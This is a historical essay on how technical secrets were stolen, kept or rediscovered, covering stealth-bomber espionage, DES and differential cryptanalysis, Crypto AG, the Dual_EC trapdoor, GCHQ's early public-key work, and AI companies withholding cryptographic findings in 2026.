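In late 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer with debts, tried to contact Soviet officials in the United States. The FBI intercepted his attempts and sent two agents who spoke fluent Russian to meet him instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage*, he brought manuals and blueprints from the stealth bomber programme to a motel on 12 December and told the agents that the documents could save the Soviet Union billions of dollars. When the agents arrested him six days later, he had just handed over more documents for $25,000 and had already arranged another sale.

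Northrop's security did not stop Cavanagh from taking secret documents to a motel room. The FBI caught him because it was watching the Soviets, his intended buyers. Government sources indicated that electronic surveillance of the Soviet embassy in Washington and the consulate in San Francisco had exposed him. If he had found a route the FBI was not monitoring, the Soviet Union would probably have received the documents.

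Noshir Gowadia was harder to stop because he could sell his skill. He worked at Northrop from 1968 to 1986 and helped develop the B-2's propulsion system. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips to China, where he designed an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to detect. He also helped with tests and analysed the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison* says China had paid him at least $110,000 by his arrest in October 2005.

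The jury also convicted him of telling the Swiss government and businesses in Germany and Israel how close a heat-seeking missile would have to be to lock on to a B-2, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *B-2 'father' gets 32 years*. He applied seventeen-year-old experience from the programme to a new problem for China, but the public evidence does not show that he gave China the bomber's design. A more discreet engineer might have gone on for longer, since Gowadia's aggressive marketing of his services drew investigators' attention, as Air Force OSI's *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case* recounts.

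### Ufimtsev's theory

An important part of the science behind stealth came from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist working on radar in Moscow, published a method for calculating how objects with sharp edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971 as part of its routine reading of Soviet technical literature.

Older methods treated a metal surface rather like a mirror. This worked well in the middle of a panel but badly near its edge, where the radar pulse sets up additional electric currents that produce their own waves. Ufimtsev worked out the contribution of these waves, so engineers could add it to the reflection from the surface. On a stealth aircraft, the panels deflect the main reflection away from the radar and the edges produce much of the echo that remains, so an engineer who ignored the edges could badly underestimate the echo.

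Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, found the translation and used it in a computer program that predicted the radar cross-section of an aircraft made of flat panels. His boss, Ben Rich, later called the paper the Rosetta Stone of stealth. Westwick gives Northrop's engineers more credit for recognising the paper's importance, but agrees that it contributed greatly to both companies' work.

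The Soviet air force had not used the theory, and Soviet authorities had not thought it worth classifying. In 1984 the CIA judged that the Soviets understood radar cross-section about as well as the Americans did, but it was certain that they had run no stealth programme in the 1970s. If the CIA was right, American secrecy about the theory cannot explain the American lead.

Part of the explanation is that applying the theory required powerful computers. Calculating the echo from a whole aircraft took an immense amount of arithmetic, and Weiss puts Soviet computers more than a decade behind Western ones. Stealthy shapes also tended to be unstable in flight, so a computer had to adjust the controls faster than a pilot could, and American agencies had already spent over a decade developing such systems. The Soviet Union also had less reason to try, since stealth was meant to defeat Soviet air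 defences.

### Skill on the factory floor

Even a complete set of blueprints would not have been enough to build a stealth aircraft, because much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, the skill that people and workshops have but documents do not capture. Workers had to make panels to unprecedented tolerances and cover them with absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. A Lockheed shop-floor manager told Westwick that the materials behaved as if they had a metabolism. Crews on the early F-117s applied the coating by hand and smoothed putty over every gap before a mission, a job they called "buttering".

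Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design group, said that the Soviets could not have copied its SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld the titanium. He had an obvious interest in saying so. A determined copier can sometimes learn the manufacturing, as Soviet engineers did after the Second World War when they reproduced the American B-29 bomber and the British Nene jet engine.

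The need for tacit knowledge therefore delays a thief, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the thief's own industry is. The CIA thought stolen technology would particularly help Soviet work on absorbing materials, because progress there came mostly from trial and error, and a thief could avoid repeating the failed experiments. An experienced engineer such as Gowadia can shorten the delay further by teaching in person. Still, this second barrier gives the owner some time after a theft, and the owner of stolen model weights might not have that time.

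### The wreck in Serbia

On 27 March 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a Serbian missile brought down an F-117 about 20 miles from Belgrade. Rescuers recovered the pilot, but the Serbs kept the wreckage and showed it on television. Richelson notes that the wreckage was later turned over to Russia.

The shootdown exposed American habits. Air Force officials blamed predictable routes, spies who watched aircraft take off from Aviano in Italy, and a missile battery that nobody had located. The aircraft may have become briefly visible to radar when it opened its bomb bay doors. Future opponents could learn from this that stealth aircraft were vulnerable at certain moments and angles.

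The wreckage also gave foreign engineers samples of the coating and structure to analyse. They could not learn from it the intact shape of the aircraft, how Lockheed had made the parts or how crews maintained the coating. General John Jumper, who led Air Combat Command, said that it would be very hard to duplicate a stealth aircraft from the pieces. He had reason to play down the loss in any case, but the Air Force did keep sending F-117s and B-2s against heavily defended targets in the same war.

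By then the F-117 was an old design. It had flat panels because of the limits of 1970s computers, and the Air Force had already moved on to curved aircraft and better coatings. In 2001 no other country seemed close to fielding a stealth combat aircraft. China first flew its J-20 stealth fighter in January 2011, after intruders had also stolen data on the newer American F-35. It is not publicly known how much the J-20 drew on the wreck in Serbia.

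## What IBM and the NSA knew about breaking ciphers and did not publish

In the 1970s American cryptographers published the whole of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) but withheld the reasons for its design. The US government adopted the cipher in 1977 to protect unclassified data. Its designers at IBM had built it to withstand a method of attack that no academic had described. After talks with the NSA they kept the method secret, and it stayed out of the open literature until about 1990.

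The secret was a technique that one mathematician could have explained to another over lunch, so its survival for some sixteen years needs explaining.

### How DES encrypts a block

DES grew out of work on cash machines. Lloyds Bank in London wanted terminals that could dispense money under the control of a central computer, and IBM had to stop thieves from forging messages between the terminals and the computer. Alan Konheim, in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, describes how IBM adapted Lucifer, a cipher by his colleague Horst Feistel. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) wanted an encryption standard for government computers, so it asked the public for candidates in 1973 and again in 1974, and chose IBM's.

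DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, under a secret key of 56 bits. It splits each block into two halves of 32 bits and then repeats the same four steps in each of sixteen rounds:

1. Take one half and duplicate some of its bits, so that 32 bits become 48.
2. Combine them with 48 bits selected from the key by an operation called XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ.
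3. Divide the result into eight groups of six bits and look up each group in its own table, called an S-box, which returns four bits.
4. Rearrange the 32 bits that come out, combine them with the other half by XOR, and swap the halves.

The security of DES depends mostly on its S-boxes. Every other step is linear, so an attacker could write it as a set of simple equations and solve them. Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, notes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that DES would be trivial to break if the S-boxes were linear too.

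Suppose an attacker has a message and its encrypted form but not the key. If he tries to trace the message through the rounds, he gets stuck almost at once, because unknown key bits enter every S-box.

### Following a difference through the rounds

Differential cryptanalysis avoids this obstacle by using pairs of messages. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a particular pattern of bits, has both encrypted under the same unknown key, and tracks the difference between them instead of the messages themselves.

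The key drops out of the difference. Suppose the six bits heading for an S-box are 110010 in the first message and 000110 in the second. They differ by 110100. If the key bits are 101101, the S-box receives 011111 and 101011, which also differ by 110100. Any other key bits would give the same result, because

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b.

So the attacker knows the difference that enters the S-box without knowing anything about the key. He cannot be sure of the output difference, but he can work out the odds of each one from the published table. An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs that differ by 110100. There are 16 possible output differences, so if the table spread them evenly, each would occur for two of the pairs. In Coppersmith's example, eight of the output differences never occur, while 0010 occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be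 right a quarter of the time.

The predicted output difference helps determine the difference that enters the S-boxes in the next round, where the attacker makes another prediction. He works out in advance the most likely path of differences through the whole cipher. He then has enormous numbers of message pairs encrypted and looks for a pair whose encrypted forms differ as predicted, because that pair probably followed the path.

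An attacker can use such a pair to narrow down the key. In the last round, the encrypted text shows the six bits that were mixed with six key bits to form each S-box's input. If the two inputs to an S-box differ by 110100 and the path implies an output difference of 0010, only 16 of the 64 possible inputs fit, which leaves only 16 of the 64 possible values for those six key bits. More pairs rule out more values.

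### The rules that blocked the attack

Coppersmith lists the rules IBM followed when it chose the S-boxes. Under one of them, no output difference may occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference. The example above is therefore as favourable to the attacker as the rule allows.

An S-box is active in a round if the two messages give it different inputs. The attacker must win a bet at every active S-box. If the bets are roughly independent, a path through n active S-boxes has a probability of at most

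(8/32)ⁿ = (1/4)ⁿ.

Other rules made every path pass through many active S-boxes. For example, if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, their outputs must differ in at least two, so a small difference spreads. For most kinds of path, these rules guarantee an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round.

The exception was a path with three neighbouring S-boxes active in every second round and none in between. An attacker can skip a few rounds at either end, so the path has to hold for only twelve of the sixteen. That means six rounds with three active S-boxes each, or 18 in all, and the general limit of (1/4)¹⁸ is about 1 in 69 billion. The designers thought this too generous and added a rule specifically against such paths. With the S-boxes they chose, the best odds for the three together are

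7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

or about 1 in 234. Winning six times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or 1 in 2^47.2. The published attack needs about that many chosen messages.

Biham and Shamir presented this attack in 1992 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*. It was the first published way to break full DES with less work than trying every key. The attack discards more than 99.9 per cent of the encrypted messages as soon as they appear. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 450 times the number of messages the attack needs.

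Coppersmith objects that this comparison makes the attack look more practical than it is. An attacker can try keys on his own computers, but he needs a machine that holds the victim's key to encrypt the chosen messages. Konheim describes a DES chip that took 16 microseconds per block. At that speed, encrypting 1.6 × 10¹⁴ blocks would take about 80 years, and the machine's owner might detect the attack during that time.

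### The "T attack" and the agreement to keep quiet

According to Coppersmith, the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the company decided not to publish the design rules for DES, because they would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

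Accounts differ on how IBM came to know it. Walter Tuchman, who led the design, said in 1976 that the company had inadvertently used classified design principles and learned this only when it sought permission to export the cipher. On that account, IBM had rediscovered something the NSA already knew. But in *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by NIST, the successor to NBS, Tuchman says he changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but did not tamper with the design.

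Before Feistel joined IBM, he worked on cryptography for the US Air Force, and Konheim thinks he may have had access to classified design techniques there. But when Tuchman asked him where the idea for Lucifer came from, Feistel credited a paper that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1949.

If IBM did find the attack independently, the NSA had lost its monopoly on the secret by 1974. IBM's cooperation limited the damage. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes an internal NSA history, according to which the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher. IBM also had reasons to stay on good terms with the government, since it wanted export approval and hoped its cipher would become the national standard. A university mathematician who made the same discovery would have had less to gain from silence.

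The government had first tried to compel secrecy, with less success. In October 1973, it imposed a secrecy order on IBM's patent application for Feistel's cipher, filed more than two years earlier. Feistel had already described his ideas in *Scientific American* that May. Konheim calls the order ludicrous, and the government lifted it after four weeks.

### The workshop of September 1976

The public soon learned that a secret existed. In September 1976, NBS invited experts to Gaithersburg, Maryland, to look for weaknesses in the proposed standard. The 42 participants included the Stanford cryptographers Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, the historian David Kahn and a television reporter from NBC. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the exchanges.

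A mathematician from Bell Labs said the S-boxes looked designed rather than random. Tuchman agreed and said IBM had selected them to make the cipher stronger. Kahn asked why IBM had not chosen them at random. When someone asked for the selection rules, Tuchman said the NSA had asked IBM not to disclose them. Hellman asked whether all of IBM's attempted attacks were classified too, and Tuchman said they were.

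John Scantlin, whose company Lexar was considering using DES to protect large money transfers, said that his staff knew how the cipher worked but not why. They had found regular patterns in the S-boxes and feared a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages at will. The chairman thought this was foolish. Tuchman said that IBM had spent 17 man-years analysing the cipher and had found no shortcut. His statement was consistent with IBM knowing about the T attack, because the S-boxes had made that attack impractical.

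Konheim, who also attended, challenged the others to invent an attack that could use a virtually unlimited number of messages and their encrypted forms. One participant suggested working forwards and backwards to meet in the middle of the sixteen rounds, and Tuchman said IBM had tried something similar without success. Nobody proposed studying pairs of messages with a chosen difference.

Parts of the defence also became public. Lexar had worked out several of IBM's design rules from the tables alone, as had Hellman and his colleagues. In June 1977 the NSA confirmed some of Lexar's findings in written comments, which NBS published with the workshop report. One confirmed finding was the rule that changing one input bit of an S-box must change at least two output bits. Readers could therefore tell that the designers had wanted small differences to spread, but the NSA did not explain in its comments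 what would happen if they did not spread.

Because the design rules were secret, the designers of DES could not defend their work by explaining it, and suspicion of the S-boxes lasted until after 1990. Designers of other ciphers could not learn from the rules either. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the many similar ciphers that followed DES rested on ad hoc arguments without theoretical justification. People relied on these ciphers, which a government that knew differential cryptanalysis might have been able to break.

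### Why the key had 56 bits

The participants argued just as much about the length of the key, which was public. An attacker with enough fast hardware can try every key without any clever mathematics. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in a day would take 256 days to try every 64-bit key and less than six minutes to try every 48-bit key.

| Source of the figure | Cost of a key-searching machine | Speed and date |
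|---|---|---|
| Hellman and Diffie | $20 million, falling to $200,000 in ten years | About 12 hours per key, feasible in 1976 |
| An earlier NBS workshop | At least $72 million | About 20 hours per key, ready by 1990 |
| Tuchman's personal estimate | About $200 million | One key a day, not before 1981 |
| Machine actually built in 1998 | About $130,000 | 4.5 days per key on average |

The last row comes from NIST; Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* gives the cost as $220,000. By either figure, the critics were right that such a machine could be built but expected it too soon. A machine at roughly the price they forecast for 1986 appeared twelve years later, and it was slower than the one they described. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built it, and a wealthy government could presumably have built one much earlier.

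Hellman told the workshop that the NSA had set the length of the key. The Senate committee found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. In an email to Konheim many years later, Tuchman attributed the limit to the design of the chip and said that the NSA had cared most about hiding the T attack. But according to the internal NSA history, the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

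The internal history deserves the most weight, because its author was writing for the agency's own staff and had no reason to invent an embarrassing request. Chip limits may still have played a part. One manufacturer told NBS that a 10 per cent increase in complexity would delay its chip by about two years. Such a limit could explain why IBM accepted 56 bits, but it does not explain why the NSA wanted 48, a length the workshop judged too short for most uses.

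The NSA therefore seems to have helped protect DES against mathematical shortcuts while making it easier to try every key. This combination would have suited an agency that wanted to protect American data from most attackers but still be able to read a DES message when it mattered enough. This is an inference from the agency's interests, and no released document describes such a plan.

The critics were right to distrust the NSA, but the weakness in DES was in the published standard. They looked for it in the secret part of the design, which made the cipher stronger.

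### Why publication did not reveal the attack

Anyone could buy the standard and study its S-boxes, yet nobody outside government and IBM is known to have found the attack for about sixteen years. One reason is that the tables don't include the reasoning behind the design. Researchers could see regularities in them but could not tell whether these were defences, trapdoors or side effects of fitting the circuits onto a chip. IBM had in fact chosen, from the strong S-boxes, those that needed the fewest components.

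There were also very few cryptography researchers outside the NSA. In 1976 NBS knew of fewer than 50, about 35 of them in universities, and the only textbooks it found were elementary. The experienced people were at the NSA, and those who had left government work stayed discreet. The mathematician Arne Beurling had broken a German cipher machine for Sweden during the war. Konheim invited him to talk about it at IBM, but Beurling's old obligations kept him from doing so.

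The strength of DES probably also delayed the discovery. A researcher who tried message pairs on the full cipher would have seen nothing useful, because even the most likely path succeeded so rarely. The idea emerged from work on FEAL, a weaker Japanese cipher. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of it by comparing the encryptions of related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work on differences that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES reduced to eight rounds but did not explain it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, using it to break four-round FEAL with only 20 chosen messages, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed.

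By then, far more people were looking for ways to break ciphers. Schneier argues that DES created the academic study of cryptography by giving researchers a serious cipher to attack. If so, publishing DES helped train the people who eventually found the secret behind its design.

Coppersmith's 1994 paper confirmed that IBM had known about the attack all along. He warns in a disclaimer that he helped design the cipher and has strong opinions about it. But the published S-boxes also support his main claim. They were fixed in the 1970s and resist the attack far better than chance would explain, so the designers very probably knew about it.

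Schneier puts the NSA two decades ahead of academics in the 1970s. The record supports a lead of about sixteen years on differential cryptanalysis, and perhaps more, since nobody outside the agency knows when the NSA discovered it. The NSA's lead was smaller in some other areas, or it did not share all it knew with IBM. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and does not require the attacker to choose it. IBM had required that no single output bit of an S-box come close to a linear function of the input bits, and Coppersmith writes that this rule helped DES resist Matsui's attack. A stricter rule that also covered combinations of output bits would have helped more, but as far as he recalls, IBM had no such rule.

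### Whether Soviet cryptanalysts knew

This shows that the secret held against academics, who had few people and no spies. The Soviet Union, the NSA's most important adversary, had a large codebreaking service, and nobody has shown that its cryptanalysts lacked the method.

A state service could have found the attack without stealing anything. The cipher and Tuchman's admission that its S-boxes followed classified principles were both in print. This was a strong hint to an experienced government cryptanalyst that the S-boxes were designed to resist some attack worth looking for. The NSA's published comments then confirmed a few of the rules. IBM found the attack with a team of about ten mathematicians and engineers and a few consultants, so a state service with more people could have done the same.

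Soviet silence doesn't show whether a Soviet service found the attack, because one that had would have kept it secret for the same reason the NSA did. The records of the German inquiries show what Germany believed about Enigma, but no comparable Soviet record is available for DES.

The Soviet Union's own cipher, GOST 28147-89, is one possible source of evidence. The government issued it as a standard in 1989. It broadly resembles DES, with 64-bit blocks, two halves and eight S-boxes, but it has a 256-bit key and 32 rounds, twice as many as DES. The extra rounds make a differential attack much harder, because the attacker's guesses must hold through more of them. But they also help against almost every other attack, so cautious designers might have chosen 32 without knowing about differential attacks.

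The S-boxes might have revealed more, as they did for DES, but the Soviet standard does not specify their contents. Its designers may have understood differential cryptanalysis and supplied carefully chosen tables in secret, or they may have left the choice open because they did not understand the attack and thought the tables mattered less. The date of the standard is not much help either, since den Boer's attack on FEAL had appeared the year before. An earlier version of the Soviet cipher existed, but we cannot tell what its designers knew without its tables and design papers.

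East German evidence shows that the Soviet bloc was at least working on similar ciphers. Courtois and co-authors describe four ciphers of Feistel's general type that East German cryptologists developed between 1970 and 1990, including a variant of DES and another with a structure that did not appear in the West until more than a decade later. ScienceBlogs' *A Cold War crypto history mystery* (2019) raises the question of whether the resemblance between American and East German methods in the early 1970s came from theft or independent invention. Neither answer would show that the East Germans knew the T attack, because a designer can use Feistel's structure without knowing the best way to break it.

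The East Germans treated Soviet cryptanalysts as a possible threat. Stephan's *Development of the Block Cipher LAMBDA1 in 1990* describes a cipher they designed as their country was leaving the Soviet bloc. The device it was meant for was originally going to use a predecessor of GOST, but they wanted a replacement that neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact countries could easily break.

Even if Moscow had the method, the NSA's secrecy may have been worthwhile. Coppersmith describes an advantage over other countries in general, many of which had far weaker cryptographic services than the Soviet Union. Those that did not know about the attack might go on using ciphers it could break.

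## Other cryptographic secrets, from GCHQ to AI companies in 2026

Critics of DES looked for a trapdoor in a part of the cipher that had none, but American intelligence did secretly weaken other encryption products. These included the cipher machines of the Swiss company Crypto AG and a random number generator called Dual_EC, whose weaknesses lasted for years even though outsiders could examine the products.

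### Crypto AG, 1970 to 2020

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over its lifetime, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. The NSA helped design the machines so that their output looked random but an informed codebreaker could read it.

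Only a few managers knew who owned the company, and some of its engineers came close to discovering the flaws. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines. The chief executive fired him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

Customers became suspicious too. Argentina suspected its machines during the Falklands War of 1982, so Crypto AG sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires. He blamed an older speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler knew nothing about the CIA. After the company paid about $1 million for his release, he began to wonder whether his interrogators had been right, and shared his doubts with journalists.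 In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines.

Several governments, including those of Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, cancelled or suspended contracts during the 1990s. Iran soon started buying again. The BND sold its share to the CIA, which continued alone until 2018. The public got proof of the ownership only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on an internal CIA history of the operation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

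Like the German navy with Enigma, the customers had heard that someone was reading their messages but had not been shown how. Replacing a country's cipher machines was expensive, and few of these governments had cryptographers who could test the company's reassurances. The operation deceived many weaker states for decades, but the Soviet Union and China, the two strongest adversaries, did have such cryptographers. They distrusted the company's ties to the West and never bought from it.

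### Dual_EC and the number behind it

Computers need unpredictable numbers to use as keys. If an eavesdropper can predict the numbers a program generates, he can work out the keys, however strong the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted.

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a special rule for adding them together. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, written sP. Calculating sP from s and P is easy, but on a well-chosen curve, finding s from P and sP is very hard. The generator has two fixed public points, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. At each step it outputs most of one coordinate of sQ, then takes a coordinate of sP as the next s.

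Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper who has d needs to try about 65,000 possibilities to reconstruct sQ. He then multiplies by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives him the generator's next internal number, and from that he can calculate everything it produces afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed that the people who had chosen the points could have known d, but could not show that anyone did. Schneier publicly advised against using Dual_EC that November. RSA Security, an American company, still kept it as the default in a widely used programming toolkit for another six years. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA Security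 denied knowingly weakening its product.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That same month, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. The number d, the most sensitive part of the secret, has never become public, but it lost most of its value because users who learned that a trapdoor existed could switch to another generator.

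The NSA could keep d secret, but it could not stop others from exploiting the design without it, and someone seems to have done so. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a different point Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software, and outside researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q years earlier. Whoever chose the new point could have picked one for which they knew the matching number.

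### GCHQ and encryption without a shared key

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British government agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, discovered what is now called public-key cryptography. This was a more important secret, and they lost it even though no one is known to have stolen it.

With Enigma or DES, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. Delivering keys to thousands of users is expensive, and an enemy may intercept them. James Ellis, who worked on GCHQ's communications security, knew of an American wartime idea for protecting telephone calls. The receiver puts noise on the line and subtracts it from what he hears, while an eavesdropper hears only the noise. As Schneier explains in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the sender needs no key because the receiver both adds and removes the noise. In 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was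 possible for written messages. His scheme relied on large tables and was impractical, so GCHQ still needed a mathematical operation to replace the tables.

Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, soon after he joined GCHQ. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. The receiver can undo this because he knows the two primes. The only known general way for anyone else to undo it is to work out the primes from N, which takes far too long if the primes are large enough.

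His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon offered an alternative. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a way to send a message securely when the sender and receiver share no secret beforehand. A simpler version, which he wrote up in 1976, lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel.

Suppose Anna and Ben openly agree to use the prime 13 and the number 2. Anna secretly picks 5 and sends Ben the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 13, which is 6. Ben secretly picks 8 and sends her the remainder for 2⁸, which is 9. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power. The remainders are the same:

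9⁵ ≡ 6⁸ ≡ 2⁴⁰ ≡ 3 (mod 13).

Anna and Ben can now use 3 as a key. An eavesdropper has seen 13, 2, 6 and 9, but to get the key he has to work out which power of 2 leaves the remainder 6. This is trivial with a prime as small as 13 but extremely hard when the prime has hundreds of digits.

Diffie and Hellman published this method in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a more general form of Cocks's method, and their version is now called RSA after their initials. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

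From then on, the only part still secret was that GCHQ had invented public key encryption first, and GCHQ kept that secret for another twenty years. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that when Diffie asked Ellis about it in the early 1980s, Ellis would say little except that "you people made much more of it than we did". GCHQ began to publish the papers in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

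Ellis's remark was fair. In December 1977, seven years after his proof, he wrote that GCHQ was considering possible uses and that many people feared an enemy could pose as a legitimate user. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. GCHQ does not claim to have thought of these. Its small, closed group worked out the mathematics first but missed one of the most valuable applications.

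GCHQ first released retyped copies of the papers, which left some room to doubt their dates. But Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) describes a secret American review from 1986 that cited the work of all three men. The review is too late to prove that they were ahead of the academics, though it shows that GCHQ did not make up the story in 1997. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

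It is not known whether Moscow learned of the discovery before 1976. Geoffrey Prime, a Soviet spy, worked for GCHQ until 1977, but no public evidence connects him with these papers.

### How quickly outsiders rediscover a secret

Guards and clearances cannot stop an outsider from discovering the same secret independently. The time this takes has varied a good deal, even within cryptography.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
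|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

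Outsiders found public-key cryptography sooner than differential cryptanalysis partly because far more of them were looking for it. Companies were beginning to connect computers over telephone lines, and strangers had no convenient way to exchange the keys they needed to communicate securely. In 1974, the year of Williamson's paper, a Berkeley student named Ralph Merkle devised a slower way to agree on a key in public. Discovering public-key cryptography also required little beyond number theory that mathematicians had known for centuries.

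It also helps to know exactly what to look for. GCHQ had Ellis's proof for more than three years before Cocks heard about the problem, which he then reportedly solved in one evening. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found their answer about five months after Diffie and Hellman published the question. Tuchman admitted that the design principles of DES were classified, but this did not give academics a precise problem to work on.

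The effect of having more researchers can be estimated roughly. If n groups work independently and each makes the discovery at an average rate of r per year, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is

e^(−nrt).

If four groups each make the discovery at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once in twenty years on average, a secret has a 37 per cent chance of lasting five years. With forty such groups, it has a 14 per cent chance of lasting one year. Real groups read the same papers and use the same tools, so they tend to make the same discovery at around the same time once the necessary ideas are available.

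The owner of a secret can try to keep people who rediscover it quiet. The NSA kept IBM quiet because the company wanted the government's goodwill, but universities were less cooperative. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, that publishing cryptographic research might break the rules on arms exports. Hellman still presented his group's papers at a conference that October. Such pressure is even weaker against researchers in other countries.

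Rediscovery is a more direct threat to a mathematical method than to model weights, because nobody will arrive at the same trillion numbers by chance. However, a rival may train a different model with similar abilities.

### The findings that AI companies withheld in 2026

By late 2026 AI companies had cryptographic secrets of their own. On 2 December NSA (2026) urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, partly because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. The same day, the agency, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

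Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

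*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not broken the encryption but might plausibly do so with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but two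 anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had. According to the sources, cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's research nearly stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic paused in October.

The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

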